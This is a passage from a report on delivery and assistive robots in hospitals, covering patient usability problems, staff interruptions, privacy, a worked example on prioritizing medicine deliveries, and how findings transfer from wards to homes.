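Videos of the sessions show more trouble than the survey suggests. About 40% of patients tried to press the pain scale on the screen, which was not a touchscreen, and half had to state their pain score at least twice. For 60%, the finger sensor did not fit because they placed their finger wrongly or could not lean far enough forward. A nurse pointed out that a patient at risk of falling might fall while reaching for it. The patients in these sessions had no physical or cognitive impairments, so frailer people would probably have had more trouble.

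Other robots let staff see and talk to patients from a distance. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) mentions a hospital that used one for two and a half months to connect staff with isolated patients and monitor the readings on the patients' medical devices. A person still handles the conversation, so a patient's refusal reaches a human directly. But operating the robot takes staff time, which may be scarce. Emergency staff face interruptions as often as every six minutes, according to a study co-written by Riek, a robotics researcher in California. In that study, staff operated a robot remotely in a simulated hospital, so it is better evidence about the design of such robots than about their effects on patients.

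### Who makes the moral choices

Delivery robots regularly run into four moral choices. In these hospitals, people had made nearly all of them in advance.

| Choice | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to serve first | Qingdao staff load the robot and enter its destinations | Staff |
| When to interrupt | TUG announces itself when it arrives | The programmer |
| What to record | The Qingdao robot films its journeys and each collection | The maker and the hospital |
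| When to call a nurse | The Munich app passes on a patient's report of pain | The patient, using buttons that the project team chose |

The Munich app also shows that a programmer's harmless-looking choice can matter. It sent requests for water, towels, cool packs and toothbrushes straight to the robot, and everything else to staff. But a patient who wants a cool pack may have a swelling or a fever, and if the robot brings the pack, the nurse may never find out. The project team could fix this by copying such requests to a nurse, without the robot having to judge anything.

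Interruptions are harder to program. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026) spent 53 hours watching nurses at an American hospital and listed 78 obstacles to using robots and similar technology. Nurses kept changing their priorities as patients' needs changed, and they already dealt with alarms whose volume did not always match their urgency. A robot that speaks when it arrives adds to these alarms. The researchers think robots currently suit background work best. In Ohneberg and Stöbich (2025), German nursing staff similarly said that intensive care and emergency departments might be unsuitable for such robots.

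A simple remedy is to let the staff on each ward choose between a spoken announcement and a silent message to a nurse's phone, so that the robot does not have to work out whether someone is dying in the next room. Staff on the post-natal ward could keep the talking robot they liked, while those on the cancer ward could collect their linen when they had time.

Video from a delivery robot can help trace a missing medicine, but a camera in a corridor also records patients and visitors who have nothing to do with the delivery. Lim and colleagues cite a Los Angeles hospital where patients worried that Moxi's eyes were a form of surveillance. Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* that hospitals need their own rules to prevent such breaches of privacy. For most deliveries, a record of who opened the compartment,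 and when, should be enough for accountability.

Florence came closest to the medication refusal case. It told patients to take their medicine but could not check whether they did, so it could not have applied a rule about when to call the nurse after a refusal. The nurses asked for a step that confirms the patient has taken the medicine, and they stressed that giving medicine also involves explaining it. *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026) reports interviews with nurses at another Singapore hospital, held before robots were in routine use there. Those nurses would accept robots only if clinical judgement stayed with nurses.

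### One robot and two requests

Suppose a delivery robot returns to the hospital pharmacy at 10:05 and finds two requests. At 10:00, one ward asked for vitamin tablets for a man who can take them any time before 11:00. At 10:04, another ward asked for a painkiller for a woman in severe pain after an operation. Each ward is ten minutes away, and the robot can carry one order at a time.

| Rule | Vitamins arrive | Painkiller arrives | Average wait |
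|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 10:15, after 15 minutes | 10:35, after 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Most urgent first | 10:35, after 35 minutes | 10:15, after 11 minutes | 23 minutes |

The urgency rule is clearly better here because it spares the woman 20 minutes of pain, and the man loses nothing that matters to him. But the average wait is the same under both rules, so a hospital that judged its robot by average delivery time would see no difference between them.

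A second compartment would help too. The Qingdao robot carries four separate boxes for four departments. If this robot could take both orders on one trip, and the wards were five minutes apart, the painkiller would arrive by 10:20 even if the vitamins went first. The woman would then wait five extra minutes instead of 20.

The urgency rule can leave routine requests waiting indefinitely. Suppose a new urgent request is waiting each time the robot returns, at 10:25 and again at 10:45. The vitamins have to leave by 10:50 to arrive on time, but if the robot takes the urgent order at 10:45, it won't be back until 11:05. A late vitamin hardly matters, but if the routine order were an antibiotic due at 11:00, the robot should alert a porter at 10:45 so that a person can carry one of the two orders. Nobody should rely on the robot for a medicine that a patient needs within minutes.

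Someone also has to decide what counts as urgent. If nurses can mark any request as urgent, those under pressure may mark too many. Georgadarellis and colleagues describe an emergency department that spent $23,000 tethering its cables so that nurses would not take them. Within about two weeks, people had cut many of them free with surgical shears, which is much harder than pressing an "urgent" button. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their own patient first, even when this disadvantages other nurses.

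It would be safer for a pharmacist to label each medicine with a priority in advance and let nurses raise it if they give a reason. A hospital with several robots could put the labels into shared software so that all the robots follow the same order. *hospOS*, by Schmidt, Greiler and colleagues, proposes a platform for managing robots that could be used for this. The robots would then be sorting labels that reflect the moral judgement of the pharmacist and nurses. A robot would be applying a moral rule only if it had to judge urgency itself, for example from a message saying that a patient "can't bear it any longer".

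### From wards to homes

Results from wards probably make robots look more dependable than they would be at home, because hospital staff make up for their failures. In Qingdao, staff take over deliveries at once if a robot strays from its path or a lift breaks down. Research assistants sent the robot Florence to each patient, with nurses nearby. If a frail patient drops a tablet on the ward, someone can pick it up, but at home it might stay under the bed while the robot records a successful delivery.

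Many people who might want a care robot at home could not have taken part in either study. Florence's patients had no impairments, and those in Munich were stable enough to need no basic care for their first 48 hours in isolation. People who could not have taken part are likely to have at least as much difficulty with screens, sensors and reaching, so the findings about these difficulties apply to them better than the high satisfaction scores do.

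Some problems are easier at home than in a hospital. A robot with one user rarely has to choose whom to serve first, and it can recognise that person more easily than a ward full of strangers. Fewer people will rush across its path, as nurses do in a hospital. When one of Florence's testers stepped in front of it to see what would happen, it braked so suddenly that it "toppled a bit".

Deciding when to call for help is harder for a robot in a home than on a hospital ward. On a ward, an unnecessary call means a short walk for a nurse, so the robot can call whenever it is unsure. At home, the same call may bring a daughter across town, but if the robot doesn't call, it may be hours before anyone visits. A threshold for calling that worked well on a ward could therefore be wrong in a home.
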